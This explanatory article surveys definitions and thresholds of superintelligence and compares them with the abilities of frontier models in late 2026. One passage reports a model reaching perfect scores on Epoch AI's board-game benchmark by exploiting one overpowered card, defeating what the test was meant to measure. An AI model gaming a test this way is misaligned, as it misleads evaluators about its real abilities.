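# What would distinguish a superintelligent system from today's AI models

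## Superintelligence and what AI models can do in late 2026

A superintelligent system, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. No company had presented such a system by the start of December 2026, though several heads of AI laboratories expected one soon.

Superintelligence can be confused with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and with narrow superhuman systems. AGI means a system roughly as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. A narrow superhuman system beats every human at one kind of task but may be useless at everything else. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) excludes the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold from superintelligence because they are narrow.

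The idea is much older than today's methods. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", though researchers now mostly call it recursive self-improvement.

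The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the subject, applied the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His "virtually" allows a few exceptions, whereas Good's definition would exclude a machine if any person still did better at even one intellectual activity. Neither man specified how far a machine must exceed human performance, and later authors have set very different thresholds.

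### Training and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In late 2026 the term covers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights.

Training starts with predicting text. Developers split an enormous collection of writing and computer code into tokens, pieces of a few letters each. The network receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so the error is close to zero if the network was nearly certain of that token and large if it had almost ruled it out. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error,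 and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar, chemistry and the rules of chess to the extent that they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in.

A network trained this way continues text in the manner of its sources, which doesn't make it reliable at solving problems, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a verifier grades the attempts, and training makes the token sequences that earned good grades more likely. A verifier is any person, program or experiment that can check an answer, even one it couldn't have found. It can be a set of automatic tests for code, or a proof checker for mathematics, such as the one for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article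 from MIT Technology Review, links the great gains in coding and mathematics to these automatic checks. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to become clear, as with the choice of a new research direction.

What a model can do also depends heavily on how people use it after training. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress. Two of them, text prediction and reinforcement learning, are part of training. The third is test-time compute, in which the model writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. More of this reasoning usually gives better answers. The fourth is agent scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. The scaffold shows the model a goal and the current state of a computer, the model writes a command, and the scaffold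 executes it and shows the model the result. This loop repeats, sometimes for days.

Several agents can also work in parallel, on separate jobs or on parts of the same one. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

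A model's weights don't change during ordinary use. What it learns during a task is held only in its context window and any notes it saves, so a new copy without those notes starts without that knowledge.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. His example is an emulated human brain running at ten thousand times the normal rate, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that rate, five hours are equivalent to nearly six years. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. He imagined a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, that planet would have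 about 700,000 of them.

The last form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom could illustrate it only by analogy, asking the reader to imagine a mind as far above ours in intelligence as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital over biological intelligence that help explain why the first two forms are so much easier to imagine. A digital system can take in and put out information very fast; a language model can read several books in seconds. With more computing power, it can reason faster or along more lines at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while it runs. Its operators can copy both its code and everything it has learned without loss. Copies can also pool their experience. Developers can train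 many instances on the record of one, and identical instances can share the raw learning signal by averaging the adjustments to their weights.

The first of these make a system faster, and the copying and pooling allow many copies to work as a collective. A firm that wants a thousand more engineers who know a project has to find and teach a thousand people, while the operator of a model that already knows the project needs only a thousand copies and the hardware to run them.

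Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 from cheaper hardware by 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms, then round down. Ten more years at that pace would multiply the total by ten billion, enough to run more instances than there are people for every instance that can run today. If spending stopped growing and the cost of a fixed job fell fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. These are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues say that each factor is uncertain. But they require no new kind of thinking from AI models, only cheaper and more extensive use of the abilities that models already have.

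Quality superintelligence can't be estimated with the same kind of arithmetic. A million chimpanzees thinking ten thousand times faster would presumably still not discover calculus, and nobody knows how to describe what would be as far beyond us as calculus is beyond a chimpanzee. Some of the digital advantages might even hinder this form of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people have to form deep models and layers of abstraction because they exchange information so slowly. A machine that exchanges information much faster has less need of these, so it may never gain the ability to form them, or may form quite different ones. Models trained on human writing do seem to reason with human abstractions, which weakens the argument, though Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it does so enough. Bostrom expected the difference between the forms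 to matter less in the long run, since a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the other two.

### A jagged profile

Current models outperform nearly everyone at some tasks and do worse than an ordinary adult at others. Researchers call this a jagged profile.

Mathematics is among the things AI models do best in late 2026. In November 2026 Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, released computer-checked proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic computation, are different. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes these alongside many smaller results from the same ten days, some of them from a 16-year-old school student who ran an AI pipeline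 on her laptop.

Theoretical physics also produced results that month, but they are harder to grade, because a proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises but not that nature obeys those premises. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a discrete grid of points in spacetime. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then led the detailed proof work. Craig considers the result much more an answer in principle than in practice. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at both Stanford and OpenAI, used the same model, and about 400 million tokens, to write an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists are still arguing over the proposal.

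AI models' abilities are uneven even within software work. Genewein and colleagues mention a port of the 500,000-line program Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and an AI search that found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted the patches. In its September post, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 18 November, in its second *Research acceleration* post (2026), OpenAI examined where the agents remain uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports the figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents managed 79% of the checks on training runs, finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running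 of trained models. The two posts are compatible because the length of a task is a poor guide to how difficult it will be for an AI system. A system can succeed at some tasks that take days and still fail, without human help, at more than half of those that take an afternoon.

Models are weaker still at tasks that require judgment. On 20 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that included tasks with no automatic check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

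Today's models are also weak at controlling robot bodies, although this is changing rapidly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 61 successes in 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

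A definition of superintelligence based on dexterity might soon be out of date, because AI models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, reports trials by the company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with sixteen tasks repeated thirty times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid trials. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a firm that sells robot evaluations, tracks the share of tasks in five older benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and from 25% to 43% in the next three months.

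It is also reasonable to ask whether folding laundry counts. Good wrote of intellectual activities, and loading a dishwasher does not feel like one. Genewein and colleagues include virtually all domains of human activity, but their report leaves out forecasts about robotics. Still, the robot's joints were the same in every episode while the model's control of them varied, so it seems fair to attribute the failures to the model.

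### Learning from practice and planning far ahead

A person who starts a new job is better at it after a month. It is especially unclear whether AI models improve in a similar way, by continually learning from their own experience after training.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes a test in which frontier models played Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game, thirty times. The models did not improve, and they scored far below expert human players. By October, GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Finding the card took considerable skill, but it does not show that the model gets better with practice in general, which is what the benchmark was meant to measure.

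ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, by contrast, found that agents do improve within a long job and that newer ones improve faster. The agents worked for long stretches in unfamiliar environments that gave them feedback. Their average performance almost exactly followed an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, and the speed of learning doubled roughly every three months across successive generations of frontier models. The thirty board games tested whether lessons carry over from one complete attempt to the next, which is closer to what an employer wants, and July's models could not do this. Epoch AI's null result is five months old, a long time in this field, and may no longer hold.

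Evidence about long-range planning is mostly indirect. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to the summary in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. If this trend continued, AI systems would eventually complete projects that take skilled humans years.

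Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google report about real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap was growing. Benchmark tasks come with a clear goal and a way to tell when it has been reached, while a year-long plan in a real organization lacks both much of the time. If OpenAI's internal horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 32-fold in 20 months, nearly enough to close a 33-fold gap. Naam's stronger point is that this horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts require.

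### The dispute of November 2026

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. By the 19th the defence press was covering the argument, and *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might come as soon as the next year. On the 22nd, after the Riemann proof had appeared, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving soon and that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of it (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). The same day OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that from 2027 AI might greatly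 speed up the development of its own successors. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (自由時報, 2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, says he asked the companies to agree on common limits. On the 25th Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, shortened a forecast he had held for nearly two decades.

These statements follow Good's reasoning, with its first step now filled in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He added that AI research can be tested. Much of it can, since researchers can measure whether code runs faster or prediction error falls. The choice of which experiment deserves a month of computing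 is harder to test, and METR's staff had just thrown out every evaluation that the models designed for them.

There is some direct evidence of a loop. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated in early November that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues call this the largest single influence on their new forecast. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what it redacted had several plausible readings. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate that most influenced the forecast, though the forecast may well be right.

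Serious sceptics no longer deny that the models are powerful. Williams, a philosopher sympathetic to their side, thinks their best arguments are that self-improvement may be slower, and superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, than others expect. He accepts that their opponents are right about the direction of progress. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the explosion is the right thing for people worried about safety to argue over. The forecasting record counts against the sceptics. Williams recalls that in 2022 a panel of superforecasters, people with a proven history of good predictions, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. Todd scored forecasts from the past eighteen months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated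 the pace of progress. The exceptions were mostly heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic.

Some of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. Lifland and colleagues mean a system better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Wang writes of one a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposes to deliver superintelligence to everyone, and Elon Musk says that SpaceX will be using a lot of it. A system could easily meet one of these descriptions years before it meets another.

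The two camps mostly agree about what present models do, and they accept the same evidence about proofs and household tasks. They disagree about how much is still missing. Neither has said exactly what it would accept as the missing part, so it is unclear which further properties a system would have to show to settle the matter.

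## How much better than humans, and at how many tasks

The thresholds for superintelligence that authors have proposed since Bostrom differ largely because they compare the machine with different people or groups. For example, outperforming the best living mathematician is much easier than outperforming all mathematicians together.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, which is the range of tasks it can do at that level. The two form the axes of a grid, shown here with examples from 2023.

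| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | crowdsourced human work |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
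| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet (this cell is ASI) |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. A program that writes English is ranked against fluent, literate English speakers, so the billions of people who speak no English don't raise its percentile.

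A system's general rating is the highest level that it meets or exceeds on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code, but Morris and colleagues placed them at Level 1 because they were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. The rating excludes physical tasks but includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. A separate scale covers how much a system may do without direction.

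Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. Under their working rules, a tester can deny a system a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, but the system can earn the level by passing the majority of a broad benchmark, to which testers keep adding new tasks. A system with uneven abilities can meet both conditions at once, so the rules can give conflicting results.

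Another problem with Level 5 is that a percentile measures only rank, so it can't show how far a system exceeds the best human. A program that beats the world's best player slightly more often than it loses belongs in the same cell as one that never loses to anybody. Level 5 also compares systems only with individual people. No single person could design an airliner, so a system could be better at it than every person alive and still be much worse than Airbus.

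The comparison also depends on which tools the people have. Morris and colleagues leave open whether those people may use AI. For a self-driving car, they might prefer a comparison with a driver who has modern driver assistance, since that is the realistic alternative. This is sensible for cars, but it means the human baseline improves whenever AI does.

### A field of experts with the technology of 2010

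Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar, with a fixed human baseline. They define an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and learning available in 2010. A group of that size is comparable to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. The system must do better in a tenth of the time or less, on virtually all tasks. For example, 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 person-years, and the system would have one year to outperform them.

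Without a fixed date, a threshold based on human performance would keep rising, because textbooks, instruments and software make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the work. Genewein and colleagues judge that their imaginary experts couldn't do this in ten years, starting in 2010. The history of AI offers some support for this judgment, since the real field started with the same tools and had got as far as GPT-3 by 2020.

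How much this adds to Level 5 depends on the task. Genewein and colleagues count the best result the group could achieve, whether from a team or from its best member. For writing a sonnet, 30,000 poets are probably no better than the best one, so the two thresholds are nearly the same. For designing an aircraft, the group is better than any individual by orders of magnitude.

Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A model no cleverer than a good engineer might therefore qualify on tasks that can be divided among many instances, if its owner had enough hardware. On this definition, the same weights could be superintelligent in one data center and not in another. That is odd if superintelligence is a property of a mind, but reasonable if the definition is meant to capture what the system can do to the world.

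Nobody can stage a contest between an AI system and tens of thousands of coordinated people. The nearest substitute is to look at problems that a whole field worked on for a long time before 2010 and failed to solve, though fields rarely coordinate that many people on anything.

Genewein and colleagues also mention a lower bar, under which a system that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. No person is an expert in every field, so a question that needs virology, patent law and materials science usually takes several specialists who can understand one another. Such a system could work on it alone.

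Genewein and colleagues also consider and reject a stricter definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people. An advantage is that the definition doesn't need to specify a date or a number of people. But the bar could be very high, because people who can steer a powerful AI well may still improve its results long after it outperforms every unaided team. Their main objection is that the name could mislead, because even if people could contribute no more thinking, they would still be needed to use the system for things that people find worthwhile.

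### An average over every computable task

Genewein and colleagues can afford to be loose about where AGI ends and ASI begins because they assume a continuum underneath. It comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who both also worked on *From AGI to ASI* nineteen years later. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

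Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

and its symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. Any game, exam or job can serve as one.
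- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.
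- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ adds up the weighted scores over all computable environments, of which there are infinitely many.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. An agent therefore has to learn from experience to score well across many environments.

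The weights need more justification than the rest of the formula. The environments in an infinite list can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but hardly anyone would predict that. Legg and Hutter want a measure that, on average, rewards agents for making the predictions sensible people would make.

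The choice of weights can determine which agent ranks higher. A simplified example has only three environments: a coin game, a maze and a card game. Their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long (real ones would be far longer), so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A specializes in the coin game, while agent B performs more evenly across all three.

| | Coin game | Maze | Card game | Legg-Hutter weights | Equal weights |
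|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | | |
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5125 | 0.4 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4875 | 0.6 |

A's score is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125, and B's is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.0875 = 0.4875, so A is the more intelligent agent by this measure. If all three environments counted equally, B would win by 0.6 to 0.4. A is much worse than B in two of the three environments, but its weighted score is higher because the environment it is good at has the shortest description.

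An agent can also score poorly because it is too specialized. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which plays chess extremely well but can do almost nothing else. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so it has a small weight. They conclude that Deep Blue would score below a simple agent that records how much reward each action has brought after each observation and usually repeats the best one, because that agent can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

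The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about where it is, with weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight toward the environments that predicted that observation. For each available action, it then averages the total future reward over all the environments not yet ruled out and everything that could happen next. It takes the action with the highest average and repeats the process. AIXI explores without being specifically instructed to, because trying something new has a high expected reward whenever the knowledge is likely to lead to more reward later.

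No computer can run AIXI, because to be sure of the shortest program for a given output, it would have to know whether each shorter program ever finishes, and no general method can establish that. The same problem affects the score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical test and described the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can get ever closer to the answer without establishing how close it is.

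A more serious problem is that K(μ) depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the language the programs are written in. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a translator, so Legg and Hutter considered the dependence harmless. But because K is an exponent, a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. In one proof, they construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They also proved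 that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine ranks it almost at the top.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident, but no one has found a definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by asking which machines are easiest for other machines to simulate, but the calculation has no stable answer. Hutter helped invent the measure, so his conclusion that it is "entirely subjective" without such a definition deserves some weight.

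Others object to weighting by simplicity at all, whichever machine is used. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives an example of what an average over all possible worlds leaves out. A passenger would be much safer in Google's self-driving car than in one driven by AIXI, because Google's system starts with a lot of knowledge about roads on Earth. Genewein and colleagues reasonably reply that AIXI is a method of learning, so one should give it the car's training data before comparing the two. A specialized system might still win on a particular set of tasks, but AIXI would overtake it once the set was wide enough.

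Genewein and colleagues use the score to argue that there is room above human ability and that a system can keep improving through that range, not as a literal measurement. Their argument seems right, and most of the objections about weights don't undermine it. But it gives no way to tell how far up the scale any actual system is.

### A margin over expert teams in each family of tasks

A more practical approach than a single score is to require a lead in one area after another, as Chojecki (2025) does in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by the energy they can use. The scale runs from fixed office automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5.

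He divides a large set of tasks into families, such as web research or software projects, and has the system and teams of human experts do the same tasks under the same limits. Each attempt gets a quality score from 0 to 1. For each family he then computes

margin = (system's average − experts' average) / standard error of the difference

The standard error is the spread of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A family counts as covered if its margin reaches a cut-off, which he suggests setting at 2. A superintelligent system must cover at least 95% of the families. Elsewhere in the same condition he requires every family to pass, which would raise the figure to 100%, but he explains that he keeps 95% as a reminder.

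The result measures how sure the testers can be that a system is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose that the experts average 0.80 and the system 0.82, and that the differences between tasks have a spread of 0.10. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.02 and the margin is 1, so the system fails. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.01 and the margin is 2, so it passes. With 400 tasks, the margin rises to 4, although the system's lead is still only 0.02. A system with a lead of 0.30 would fail if it were tested on only five tasks with a spread of 0.40, because its margin would be about 1.7.

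Dividing each lead by the spread alone would fix this. The slight lead would then score 0.2 and the large one 0.75, however many tasks the testers added. Someone would still have to decide how high a score must be to count as "super".

Chojecki's cut-offs don't help with that decision. A margin of 2 corresponds roughly to the conventional 95% standard of statistical significance, which researchers use to guard against chance. He doesn't derive the 95% coverage from anything. He presents such values as defaults that a tester should publish in advance, and he says the paper is theoretical. It includes no tests of real agents, and the numbers in its illustration are synthetic.

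Chojecki also requires, among other things, high scores for cost and coordination and a high rate of self-revision or of adopting new tools. A system that outperformed every expert team but no longer changed would therefore not qualify. He also proves that a sufficiently good self-improving agent must become superintelligent, but the proof assumes that the agent's margin in every family keeps growing at some minimum rate until it passes the cut-off, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

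Even so, testing each family of tasks separately has an advantage over the Legg-Hutter score, because a huge lead at chess can't make up for failure at contract law.

### Whether intelligence forms a single line

All these thresholds assume that a machine can meaningfully be ranked above or below people in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that it can, at least in the usual sense. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they object to combining many abilities into one number.

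They argue that there are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type matters. Any formula that produces a score depends on those choices. A system may score 3.56 on "Model X", but there will always be an about equally plausible "Model Y" that gives a very different result. Agents A and B above are a small example, with simplicity weights as Model X and equal weights as Model Y.

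Human abilities are a peculiar mix too, so using humans as the yardstick doesn't solve this problem. People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, and they can't sense electric fields in water or compute a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the tasks humans happen to favour should define general intelligence, when they are such a small part of the tasks a mind could face. IQ tests don't help either, because language models already score above the human average on them and no one concludes that they match people at everything else.

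They propose to call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, and may make absurd mistakes even in the subjects it is best at. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't show that an image classifier understands nothing, any more than falling for an optical illusion shows this about a person. This counts against Morris and colleagues' rule, which would deny a system a level because of a few failures. It counts equally against inferring broad ability from one brilliant result, as enthusiasts do.

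Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict "hyperintelligence", the philosopher Susan Schneider's word for a broad class that includes systems with superhuman strengths and serious gaps. They think a system that outperforms people at virtually everything is much less likely as long as machines and brains have different architectures.

The best reply is that we can sometimes rank agents without deciding how much each task counts. Add an agent C to the toy case, with scores of 0.95 in the coin game, 0.7 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. C beats both A and B at every task, so it ranks above them however the tasks are weighted, even though A and B have no natural order between themselves. If superintelligence means a large lead on virtually every task, a superintelligent system is in C's position, and the argument over Model X and Model Y loses most of its force. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant something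 similar for narrow systems when they accept that chess machines are narrow compared with people "by almost any plausible metric".

However, the reply only works if the set of tasks is limited. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is ever in C's position over all computable environments, because for any agent one can build an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes its rival. Genewein and colleagues suggest excluding such environments by restricting the set to tasks of present and future human interest. This restriction is centred on humans, but Bostrom's definition also refers to domains of interest, and the people who worry about superintelligence care about science, war and persuasion.

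The word "virtually" causes a second difficulty. It allows some exceptions, so whether a system beats humans overall again depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a system leads by the same amount on every ordinary task and trails by that amount on every exception. Humans then come out ahead only if the exceptions carry more than half of the total weight. If the system trails by three times as much as it leads, the threshold falls to a quarter. So a system with a few minor exceptions comes out ahead on any sensible weighting, but one with large gaps in things people care about may not.

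Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore most clearly right about the systems of 2026 and about AGI, where some abilities are above the human level and others below it, so the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. Their objection would weaken as machines caught up in the areas where they lag behind humans. Whether they will catch up is an empirical question. Machines still struggle with manual dexterity, an example the two gave in February 2026, but robot control has improved so much since then that dexterity seems unlikely to be a permanent exception.

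### A chess engine, AlphaFold and a frontier model

Almost everyone agrees that AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish are superhuman but not superintelligent, which makes them useful test cases. A good threshold should classify them the same way. The last column applies the thresholds to a frontier model from late 2026, and some entries in that column are estimates.

| Threshold | Stockfish | AlphaFold | Frontier model |
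|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 100% of humans | at chess only | at protein structure only | at some tasks, far from all |
| Better than a field of experts from 2010 | unclear even at chess | at prediction from sequence only | perhaps in parts of mathematics |
| People can add nothing | nearly true at chess | no | no |
| Legg-Hutter score | very low | very low | unknown, but probably much higher |
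| Margin over experts in 95% of task families | one family | one family | too few families |

Every threshold keeps Stockfish and AlphaFold out, and always on grounds of breadth. The tests of depth give less tidy results.

No system can outperform experts on a task they already do perfectly, and chess may be such a task. The experts of 2010 would have the technology of 2010, which already included chess engines stronger than any human. Thousands of grandmasters with those engines and ten years to think about one game might well hold Stockfish to a draw. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most strong players believe, no conceivable intelligence could do better against them. On addition sums, experts and machine would both score 1 every time, so Chojecki's margin would be zero divided by zero. A threshold that requires a lead on virtually all tasks therefore has to exclude those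 where no lead is possible.

Whether AlphaFold outperforms human experts depends on how the task is defined. It would surely predict a protein's shape from its sequence alone better than a whole field of biologists using 2010 methods, and in far less than a tenth of the time. If the biologists could also measure the shape in a laboratory, they would be slower but often more accurate. For the same reason, AlphaFold fails the obsolescence test even in its own specialty, since a biologist who checks its predictions by experiment does better than AlphaFold alone. By contrast, a chess grandmaster who overrules Stockfish usually makes the move worse.

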